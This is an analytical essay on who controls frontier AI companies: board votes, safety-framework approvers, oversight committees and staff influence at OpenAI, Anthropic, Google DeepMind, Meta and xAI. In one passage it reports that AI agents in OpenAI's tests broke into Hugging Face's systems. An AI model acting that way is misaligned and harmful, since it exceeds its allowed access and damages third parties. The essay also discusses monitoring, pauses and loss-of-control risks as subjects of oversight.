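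Less is public about DeepSeek and Moonshot than about the third Chinese company, Alibaba. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and owned about 84 per cent of DeepSeek in early 2025, according to Chinese company records. Moonshot is run by its founder, Yang Zhilin. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it owned about 36 per cent of Moonshot, but neither company has published how Moonshot's votes are divided. Alibaba is publicly listed and explains its own rules in detail. A partnership of senior managers, which chooses its own members and had 17 of them in 2025, nominates most of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. DeepSeek's majority ownership by a founder and Alibaba's self-selecting partnership both resemble arrangements at companies in California.

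### Thirteen people or 56

| Company | Smallest group that can decide | Who they are | Everyone with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | A majority of the company's nine directors | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4 | Four of seven directors; on general shareholder matters, four of seven founders | 14 |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | 2 | Page and Brin | about 10 |
| Meta | 1 | Zuckerberg | about 14 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 1 | Musk | about 8 |
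| **Total** | **13** | | **about 56** |

The right-hand column counts each person once, even if they sit on two boards. The figures for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are the least certain because they come from board lists that predate the latest changes. Each could be off by two or three.

About 28 of the 43 people included only in the larger total are directors of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX who don't control the votes. They can question a chief executive and, at Alphabet, dismiss one, but they keep their seats only as long as one or two shareholders want them there. The other 15 are at OpenAI and Anthropic and have real votes, though a majority may form without them. Any of them could be the fifth director or fourth founder needed for a majority in the next dispute. A count of everyone who could ever cast a decisive vote should therefore include these 15 but leave out most of the 28.

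For the same reason, nobody can name all 13. Zuckerberg, Musk, Page and Brin are always among them, but the other nine are whoever forms a majority in a given vote at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Starting with the people who choose the directors, instead of the directors themselves, hardly changes the total, which would be 12. Anthropic's figure would fall to two, a majority of its three trustees, and OpenAI's would rise to six, a majority of the Foundation's board.

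Only two of the five men on The Economist's list, Zuckerberg and Musk, hold the final vote at their companies by themselves. The list omits Page and Brin, who can together replace Pichai.

### The vote that OpenAI's board won and lost

These numbers describe what people are entitled to do. A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 tested what such an entitlement is worth.

OpenAI's board then had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chair, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. Their four votes were the minimum needed for a majority. They announced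 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

Shareholders could not vote the directors down, because the board belonged to the non-profit organisation. The directors also had no legal duty to increase profits for investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that Altman had helped to design the board that way. Four people held the final vote that Friday, but a prediction based on that count would have been wrong about the outcome.

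Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many of those employees held OpenAI shares, which the crisis might have made worthless. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

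Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. TIME writes that two of the three directors who dismissed Altman resigned, but that count omits Sutskever, who had cast the fourth vote and then changed sides. Altman did not regain his own board seat until March 2024.

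The directors who voted to dismiss Altman gave way because they would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the offer was worth making because they were ready to go. Either the employees or Microsoft alone probably could not have reversed the decision. Nobody overturned the vote itself. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, though nothing he had done obliged them to dismiss him.

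In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had for years kept information from the board and in some cases lied to it. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In her view, employees supported Altman partly because they had been led to think the company would collapse without him, and partly because some of them feared retaliation if he came back. That month, she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that the experience had convinced them that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure to make a profit, and that governments must regulate them.

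Toner was on the losing side, and Stokel-Walker reports that people still disagree about what caused the dispute. Taylor rejected her account at the time, saying the review had found that the dismissal wasn't based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But whoever was right about Altman, directors who learn about a product when the public does can't decide whether to release it, though they can still remove the person responsible.

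Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Her answer still looks right, because four directors could dismiss a chief executive whom the founders and most of the staff support. OpenAI's employees had no votes in 2023 and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and if thezvi has read the prospectus correctly, they could also use their Class E shares to help the founders overrule the trust. At Meta and SpaceX, dismissing the chief executive is close to impossible, because he can remove the directors.

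## Who decides on a training run or a release?

Directors and founders can replace a chief executive, but they rarely decide whether to train or release a particular model. The approvers do, and no company publishes a list of them. The best public evidence is each company's safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and who decides whether a model may proceed.

These frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They don't cover most decisions about a model, including how much computing power it gets. They also describe how a company intends to decide, which may differ from how it decides in practice.

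### OpenAI's chief executive and his advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in force since April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels: High, for those that make an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical, for those that open a route with no ready precedent. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reads both and can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

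The chief executive, "or a person designated by them", then makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The group can't delay him, because the leadership may decide without it. So on paper, one person approves an ordinary OpenAI release, and the group only advises. Outsiders can't tell whether Sam Altman decided on a given model himself or delegated the decision.

A model with a High ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical ability needs them during development too. The framework does not require approval to start an ordinary training run.

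The Critical rule first mattered in August 2026. In July, OpenAI had discovered that AI agents in its tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August it concluded that a different model, Astra, might have a Critical ability in hacking. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards, on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026).

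Neither announcement names the person who ordered the pause or the restart. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki briefed reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the person who explains a company's decision is often not the one who made it.

OpenAI did describe who can interrupt a run in an emergency. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Employees far below Altman can therefore pause a run, though they presumably can't cancel it. Many more people can pause a run than can approve one.

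OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and reports conflict over who prepares the evidence for it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, update to *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Zico Kolter's committee

The Safety and Security Committee has more power than the advisory group. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* listed four members:

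- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

Altman had also sat on the committee but stepped down that year.

Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, which makes five members if nobody has left. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said he will take no part in the center's model evaluations or in any matter there involving OpenAI.

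In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

His appointment gives the Foundation 11 directors instead of ten, if there have been no other changes. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings without a vote, but they can vote at the Foundation. If the company's nine directors dismissed Altman by five to four, the four who lost could now reverse the decision at the Foundation by six to five if both men sided with them.

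Accounts of the committee's power over models differ. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), says it has the final say over releases, including Astra's. OpenAI's own wording is weaker. In 2024 it gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can demand information and review decisions, which the board may reverse. Delaware's attorney general set stronger terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, which let the committee require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

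These accounts are compatible if "final say" means the last chance to refuse. Altman or his delegate approves a model, and the committee can stop it. Nothing OpenAI has published requires the committee to vote before each release, so its members approve a model only in the loose sense of not stopping it.

The committee is not publicly known to have stopped anything. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). By the time Christiano joined, Kolter had still not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but its head of safety systems gave the explanation, and the committee's part in the decision is unknown. The committee may get what it wants in private, long before anyone sets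 a release date. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could be a very big deal or could "just be the words on paper".

A committee of part-time directors also depends on employees to tell it what is going wrong. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI had handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and had not been dismissed for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders don't have the evidence to settle the dispute.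 But the reply came from managers whose work the committee oversees, and a frightened employee might have found a reply from Kolter more reassuring.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic gives the decision to two people. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists assess the dangers and write a draft, which colleagues and usually outside experts criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any development or release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

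Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders, in October 2024. The policy doesn't cover disagreements between him and Dario Amodei. Anthropic has two approvers if either can refuse, but only one if Amodei can overrule Kaplan, as chief executives usually can with their staff.

The board and the trust must also approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same threat. Any company in a race could find that argument convenient, so it makes sense to have people outside management judge it. Those people could still misjudge how dangerous rivals' models are, and they would rely largely on Anthropic's staff for the comparison.

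The trust gained other powers in April 2026. It can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The chief executive can't change the policy alone, because the board must approve changes after consulting the trust.

The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the policy covers training as well as release. But the risk reports are done on a schedule and mostly assess existing models. The policy does not require a new training run to wait until the two approvers agree.

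### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies are vaguer. They set out the rules described below in 2025 and may have revised them since.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists dangerous levels of ability. When a model reaches one, Google writes a safety case, which argues that the safeguards are good enough. An "appropriate" governance body must accept the safety case before the model's general release. In February 2025 Google gave as examples DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, but it didn't commit to using any particular one. That April, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and Helen King and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google later extended the reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

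Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a release or ask for more testing or better safeguards. Meta did not list the team's members. It promised to stop developing a model that reached the framework's highest risk level.

xAI's framework of August 2025 relies on "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular dangers. It leaves open who approves a release, and Elon Musk's control of the company makes him the obvious candidate.

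| Company | Prepares the evidence | Advises | Decides | Can overrule or must also agree | Start of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee; board | Only for Critical abilities |
| Anthropic | In-house specialists | Colleagues and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if marginal risk is central | Covers development, but sets no approval before a run |
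| Google DeepMind | Safety and evaluation staff | Unspecified | An "appropriate" council | Unspecified | Not covered |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | "A leadership team" | Unspecified | Development stops at the highest risk level |
| xAI | Unspecified | Risk owners | Unspecified | Unspecified | Not covered |

None of the five requires a named person to approve an ordinary training run before it begins, although a run commits far more money than most releases do. A framework built around test results is hard to apply at that stage because there is no finished model to test.

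### Who restricted Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead created a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to selected organisations that would use the model to secure their software. OpenAI and Google later restricted their own best hacking models in similar ways, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

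Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April, five days after its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect. If the usual procedure applied and Kaplan was still the Responsible Scaling Officer, he and Amodei made the decision.

But the procedure may not have applied. The current policy lists biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research as the dangers that call for stronger protection. It has no separate threshold for hacking. Anthropic has updated the policy three times since version 3.1, and it didn't mention removing a hacking threshold in its notes on the first two updates, versions 3.2 and 3.3. According to its change log, Anthropic had also just clarified that it could take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate, even if the policy didn't require them. A voluntary restriction could have come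 from Amodei alone, from the executives as a group or from all seven founders.

Nobody has said publicly who proposed the restriction or whether anyone objected. The outcome and the date are public, but the names come only from an organisation chart. Amodei almost certainly agreed, since a company is very unlikely to withhold its best model against its chief executive's wishes.

### Who divides OpenAI's computing power?

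More is known about a decision that no safety framework covers. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, led much of the work on its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. He left in January 2026 after almost seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there.

The Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the events, reported the next month that Tworek had asked for more computing power and staff to study continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning without losing what it already knows. The leadership refused, and the disagreement ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. The sources said Pachocki doubted Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of language model was more promising. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the wider suggestion that OpenAI was neglecting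 long-term research and said such work still received most of the company's computing power.

Pachocki's role is consistent with how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the allocation of computing power in an October 2025 interview. Brockman said that senior leaders, including Altman and Fidji Simo, then head of applications, divided it between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share. By that account, Pachocki and Chen could refuse Tworek's request without asking the board or the Safety Advisory Group. Altman could have overruled them, but there is no report that he did.

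This is better evidence of authority than the Mythos announcement because two senior people wanted different things and one prevailed. It also shows that a decision about training can be made before any safety review begins, since a model that never gets enough computing power produces no test results for the advisers to read.

One dispute can't show how often Pachocki gets his way, and he may have had the better scientific argument. Still, a list of approvers based only on safety frameworks would leave out both him and Chen.

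### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for claims that somebody can say no. A company's answer must contain four things:

- a person who had the authority to decide and can explain the decision afterwards (a committee or job title is not enough)
- the date the arrangement took effect
- a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
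- a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened

All five companies meet the test for the date but not for the number. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. An outsider can't learn from either figure how often a warning changed a decision.

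Whether the companies name the people who decide is harder to judge. Anthropic's policy gives two job titles, and both identify a known person if Kaplan still holds his post. OpenAI's policy identifies Altman, unless he delegates the decision. Google's "appropriate" council and Meta's "leadership team" don't identify any particular person, and xAI's framework doesn't specify even a group. If a job title doesn't count as a name, all five companies fail. That seems harsh on Anthropic, because anyone can look up who its chief executive is.

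OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest records of stopping a training run or release. OpenAI paused training in August and withheld a model in September. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April and delayed a training run in November. Google limited Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to vetted defenders, which is at least a partial stop. No comparable decision at Meta or xAI has become public. Each company stopped itself, so these examples don't show that a committee or an adviser could stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept even "we have not yet stopped anything" as an answer, so Kolter's refusal to discuss his committee's record fails the test.

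The test measures openness better than it measures control. A company could pass by publishing a name, a date and a number for a very weak safeguard, while a company with a strong but secret one would fail. The number is also hard to interpret, because frequent stops might mean vigilant supervision or sloppy work earlier on. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to count decisions that changed before a stop became necessary. They also want objections to come from people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the project going ahead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks weak by that standard, because the leadership it advises also chooses its members and can decline to reappoint them.

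They add that no laboratory has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. OpenAI has since let more outsiders in, signing agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The newsletter welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Apollo's reports could embarrass OpenAI, which might be enough to change a decision, but the published terms don't give Apollo the power to halt a run.

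### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe the internal governance practices that implement it and how they review risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require them to name the people who decide.

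OpenAI's response, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, reveals little about who decides on releases. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law. For European purposes, it makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible and gives oversight to that company's board. For more detail, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, the voluntary document that OpenAI is rewriting.

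The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more specific information. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter must define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. A job title, such as head of research, is enough. Companies send the full framework describing these roles to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. EU officials may therefore know more than has been published about who approves training runs and releases at the four signatories.

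The person most clearly identified is Kolter, who is named in a memorandum that OpenAI negotiated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, when the company restructured in October 2025. The memorandum guaranteed Kolter access to OpenAI's board meetings and to information about safety decisions. Kolter is the only person it names apart from Bonta, O'Brien reported. Kolter's role is oversight, and the memorandum does not identify the person who approves the models.

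### Between six and 40 approvers

A count of approvers has to be a range. The low figures include only the people who seem to have to agree to an ordinary release. The high figures also include people who can block a release, people whose approval is needed only in special cases, and people who control the computing power for a large run.

| Company | Low | High | Who is in the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
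| OpenAI | 1 | 8 | Altman, Pachocki, Chen and five members of the Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | 2 | 11 | Amodei, Kaplan, chief compute officer Tom Brown, five other directors and three trustees |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 12 | Sundar Pichai, Koray Kavukcuoglu and a council of ten |
| Meta | 1 | 5 | Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang, Nat Friedman and the two heads of Meta Compute |
| xAI | 1 | 4 | Musk and three risk owners |
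| **Total** | **6** | **40** | |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which total three to 19 people, rest mostly on published rules. They also depend on the assumptions that anyone Altman delegates to is already on the list, that Amodei can't simply overrule Kaplan, and that Brown has a say over large runs. Anthropic's high figure excludes the board seat that was empty in October.

The figures for the other three companies, which total three to 21 people, are much less certain. Google doesn't publish the size of its councils, so ten is a guess. Meta's five are the people most likely to make up its leadership team, judging by their jobs. xAI's figure is based on the assumptions that it has one risk owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that Musk listens to them.

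The low total better fits a strict definition of an approver. Most of the other 34 people can intervene, but a training run or release can usually go ahead without their active agreement. The total excludes on-call staff who can pause a run over a suspected security breach, and rivals and governments that pressure the people who decide.

About half of the 40, including everyone on Anthropic's list, also sit on a body that holds a final vote. Including Christiano, about 57 people across the five companies sit on such a body. Because the two levels overlap, they contain at most about 77 people in total, rather than 97 (40 plus 57).

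## How much do researchers and engineers decide?

At the five American companies, at most about 77 people hold a final vote or some power to approve or block a model. Thousands of researchers and engineers do the work, and few of them have a formal say over what their company trains or releases. But they know how to build the models, and many of the directors and trustees above them don't.

### How many people work at the five companies?

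Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to prospectus figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, The Information reported that year. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 and planned to have 8,000 by December. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) lists product development, engineering, research and sales as the main areas for the new jobs.

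Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates that Google DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026, while the jobs site TrueUp estimates 7,000. Google keeps moving teams in and out of the unit, which may explain part of the gap. In October 2025, CNBC reported that Meta's AI laboratory had just under 3,000 people after cutting about 600 jobs.

xAI is harder to size now that it belongs to SpaceX. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled its training data, according to Business Insider, so a large part of its workforce was doing that job. DeepSeek was far smaller than any of the five, with somewhere between 150 and 200 employees in press reports from early 2025.

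Excluding xAI and DeepSeek, these figures add up to between 17,000 and 20,000 people. Many of them play no part in building models. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a study by Anthropic's own Anthropic Institute, which found that technical staff made up 56 per cent of the company's workforce in 2026, down from 61 per cent a year earlier. That is about 3,000 technical staff in 2026. Technical hiring continued, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster.

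Revelio classifies 42 per cent of DeepMind's staff as engineering, 36 per cent as finance and operations, and 22 per cent as sales and marketing. A research laboratory seems unlikely to employ that many salespeople. The breakdown has no category for research, so Revelio has presumably put many scientists under one of the other headings.

If the other companies had the same share of technical staff as Anthropic (56 per cent), about 9,000 to 11,000 people would be in technical jobs. That figure still overstates the number of people who build models, because it includes engineers who work on apps, billing and internal tools.

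### Names on a technical report

Some companies credit the people who worked on a new model in its technical report. These lists identify the model's contributors better than a payroll does, but each company has its own rules about whom to include.

| Model | Date of report | People credited | How the list is arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 280 | By area of work, with core contributors and named leads |
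| Gemini 1.0 (Google) | December 2023 | more than 900 | Leads, core contributors and contributors |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | more than 500 | Core contributors and contributors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 200 | By type of work, then alphabetically |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | July 2025 | about 3,300 | One long list |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | between 150 and 200 | Alphabetically |

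GPT-4's contributor list is old but unusually informative. It names 18 core contributors to pretraining, nearly all with titles such as optimisation lead or hardware correctness lead. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, was the overall lead. Roughly 40 to 50 people led or managed some part of the whole project.

Google credited more than three times as many people for Gemini 2.5 as for Gemini 1.0, but it is very unlikely that three times as many people made the important choices. Google gave credit more widely. The names aren't listed by rank, since the initials of the first few dozen spell out a joke about how fast Gemini thinks.

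The title "core contributor" can also be misleading. Meta gave it to anyone who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, and listed those who worked on it for at least a fifth as contributors. A junior engineer who stayed throughout was therefore "core", while a senior scientist who settled one decisive question in a month might not be listed at all.

DeepSeek listed about three quarters of its contributors under research and engineering, and the rest under data annotation or business and compliance. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the company and owned most of it, appears in alphabetical order among the researchers, with nothing to show that he was in charge.

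Naming researchers publicly helps their careers, and so helps a company hire, but it also gives rivals a list of people to poach. Anthropic's model cards from 2024 and 2025 credited only the company. DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish their models' weights and much of their method, so adding names gives away relatively little more.

No contributor list shows who chose the design, whose proposal lost, or who could have cancelled the project. The lists also go out of date. Gemini 1.0's report named Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu as programme leads, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals as overall technical leads. By the end of August 2026, only Kavukcuoglu among the four still had a job running Gemini.

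### Between 100 and 250 technical leads

There are two rough ways to estimate how many technical leads the five companies have.

The organisation charts of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta show about 168 people, leaving out Anthropic's outside directors and trustees. If half of them work in sales, law, finance or policy, about 84 technical people remain. Adding 15 or 20 for xAI gives roughly 100.

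GPT-4's credits suggest a higher number. OpenAI had 40 to 50 leads for that model, and if each of the five companies has that many, the total is 200 to 250. OpenAI may well have more leads today, since it builds several models at once and has about 12 times as many employees as it did just before GPT-4 came out. But some of the GPT-4 titles covered narrow jobs that hardly count as a major part of the model. Core modelling teams also stay small as companies grow, according to Interconnects, which is another reason not to multiply by 12.

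A range of 100 to 250, or 20 to 50 per company, seems reasonable. About ten of these people, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, are already among the 77. The top three levels therefore contain at most about 170 to 320 people, or 1 to 2 per cent of the workforce. The organisation charts' full total is 228, made up of the 168 people, Anthropic's ten outside directors and trustees, and about 50 SpaceX and xAI executives. That total falls between 170 and 320, but this is weak confirmation because the low estimate comes from the same charts.

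### The case for staff power

The Brookings essay argues that staff have power because they are scarce. An experienced AI technologist once told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author accepts that the number has grown. But the work often needs PhD-level training, which takes years, so a laboratory that loses its best people can't quickly replace them. Losing them could be fatal to the laboratory, so its leaders have to listen to them.

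Staff also make choices that never reach an executive. They influence how a new model gets tested, which features come first and who joins the team. Employees of AI companies have resisted military contracts, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer, and pushed executives into creating oversight bodies. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave.

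The essay's author says that executives agree with this in private. This claim is hard to check, and executives have a strong incentive to tell valuable employees that they are powerful.

Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and company leaders control that money. Some employees have resigned after finding that they couldn't change their company's direction, and the essay's author expects others to replace them, often with similar ideas. Jerry Tworek couldn't get the computing power he wanted even as a vice-president at OpenAI.

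Both sides can be right because they are mostly describing different decisions. An engineer who chooses which documents to filter out of the training data may affect a model's behaviour more than any director will, but can't decide whether the company sells the model to an army. Small technical choices add up, though the employees who make them usually work towards a goal that somebody else has set.

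Brookings suggests that staff could turn their influence into authority by electing a board member or forming a works council, a body that management must consult. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction with its Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Early employees own the most stock and can pledge the most, so recent hires will probably have very little say.

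### Are engineers becoming easier to replace?

AI agents now do much of the work for which engineers were once scarce. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In August, agents that employees directed worked about six times as many hours as the employees did, and 19 times as many in research teams, Financial Express reported.

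Junior staff fell from 27 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires to 9 per cent in less than two years. In an April survey, around a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Managers now look more for independence and judgement than for particular technical skills, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

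Two of the study's four authors are economists at Anthropic, which sells the agents they studied. The authors warn that more code isn't necessarily better code. Still, if the figures are roughly right, a walkout by junior programmers would hurt Anthropic less than it would have in 2023. Losing the people who decide what the agents work on might hurt more, since each now directs far more labour. Staff power would then depend more on who threatened to leave than on how many did.

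### What does a $250 million offer show?

Brookings mentions pay packages of $5 million a year or more for outstanding researchers. Later in 2025, Meta offered $250 million to hire one AI researcher, according to Mother Jones (2026).

An offer of that size is good evidence that Meta thought very few people could do the job, but not that the researcher would have decided what Meta trained. Someone whom several companies want can ask for money, computing power or a say in decisions, and outsiders usually find out only about the money. Even after paying a high price for Noam Shazeer, for example, Google cut the computing power of one of his teams.

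High pay can also make it harder to leave. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026. Holders could already exercise options worth $50.1 billion, but most of the remaining $48 billion depended on conditions such as staying at the company. An employee who objects to a decision while waiting for shares has a strong reason to keep quiet. The same pay makes it easier to resign once the shares have vested and the employee can sell them.

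### Who left Google, and what did they take?

Google's loss of researchers in 2026 is a better test of their influence than pay is, because people actually left. Besides Shazeer, Google lost John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who went to Anthropic. Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le left with Dean and Vinyals in August, and their new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate machine-learning research. One employee called the departures an earthquake, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026).

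Google was still hiring more people than it lost. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was about two to one, according to data from Zeki that Fortune (2026) published. Dean and a new graduate count equally in this ratio, so hires could outnumber departures even while the most experienced people were leaving.

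The departures coincided with a delay to Google's flagship Gemini model, which had been planned for June and was months late. They may have made the delay worse, but they can't have been the original cause, because it began before Dean's group left. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* also reports that researchers were leaving partly because Google had fallen behind.

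Later events mostly support the sceptics. Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind in the same announcement. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reported that Google also became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply its cloud computing. Dean's team no longer works for Google but still depends on it for funding and computing.

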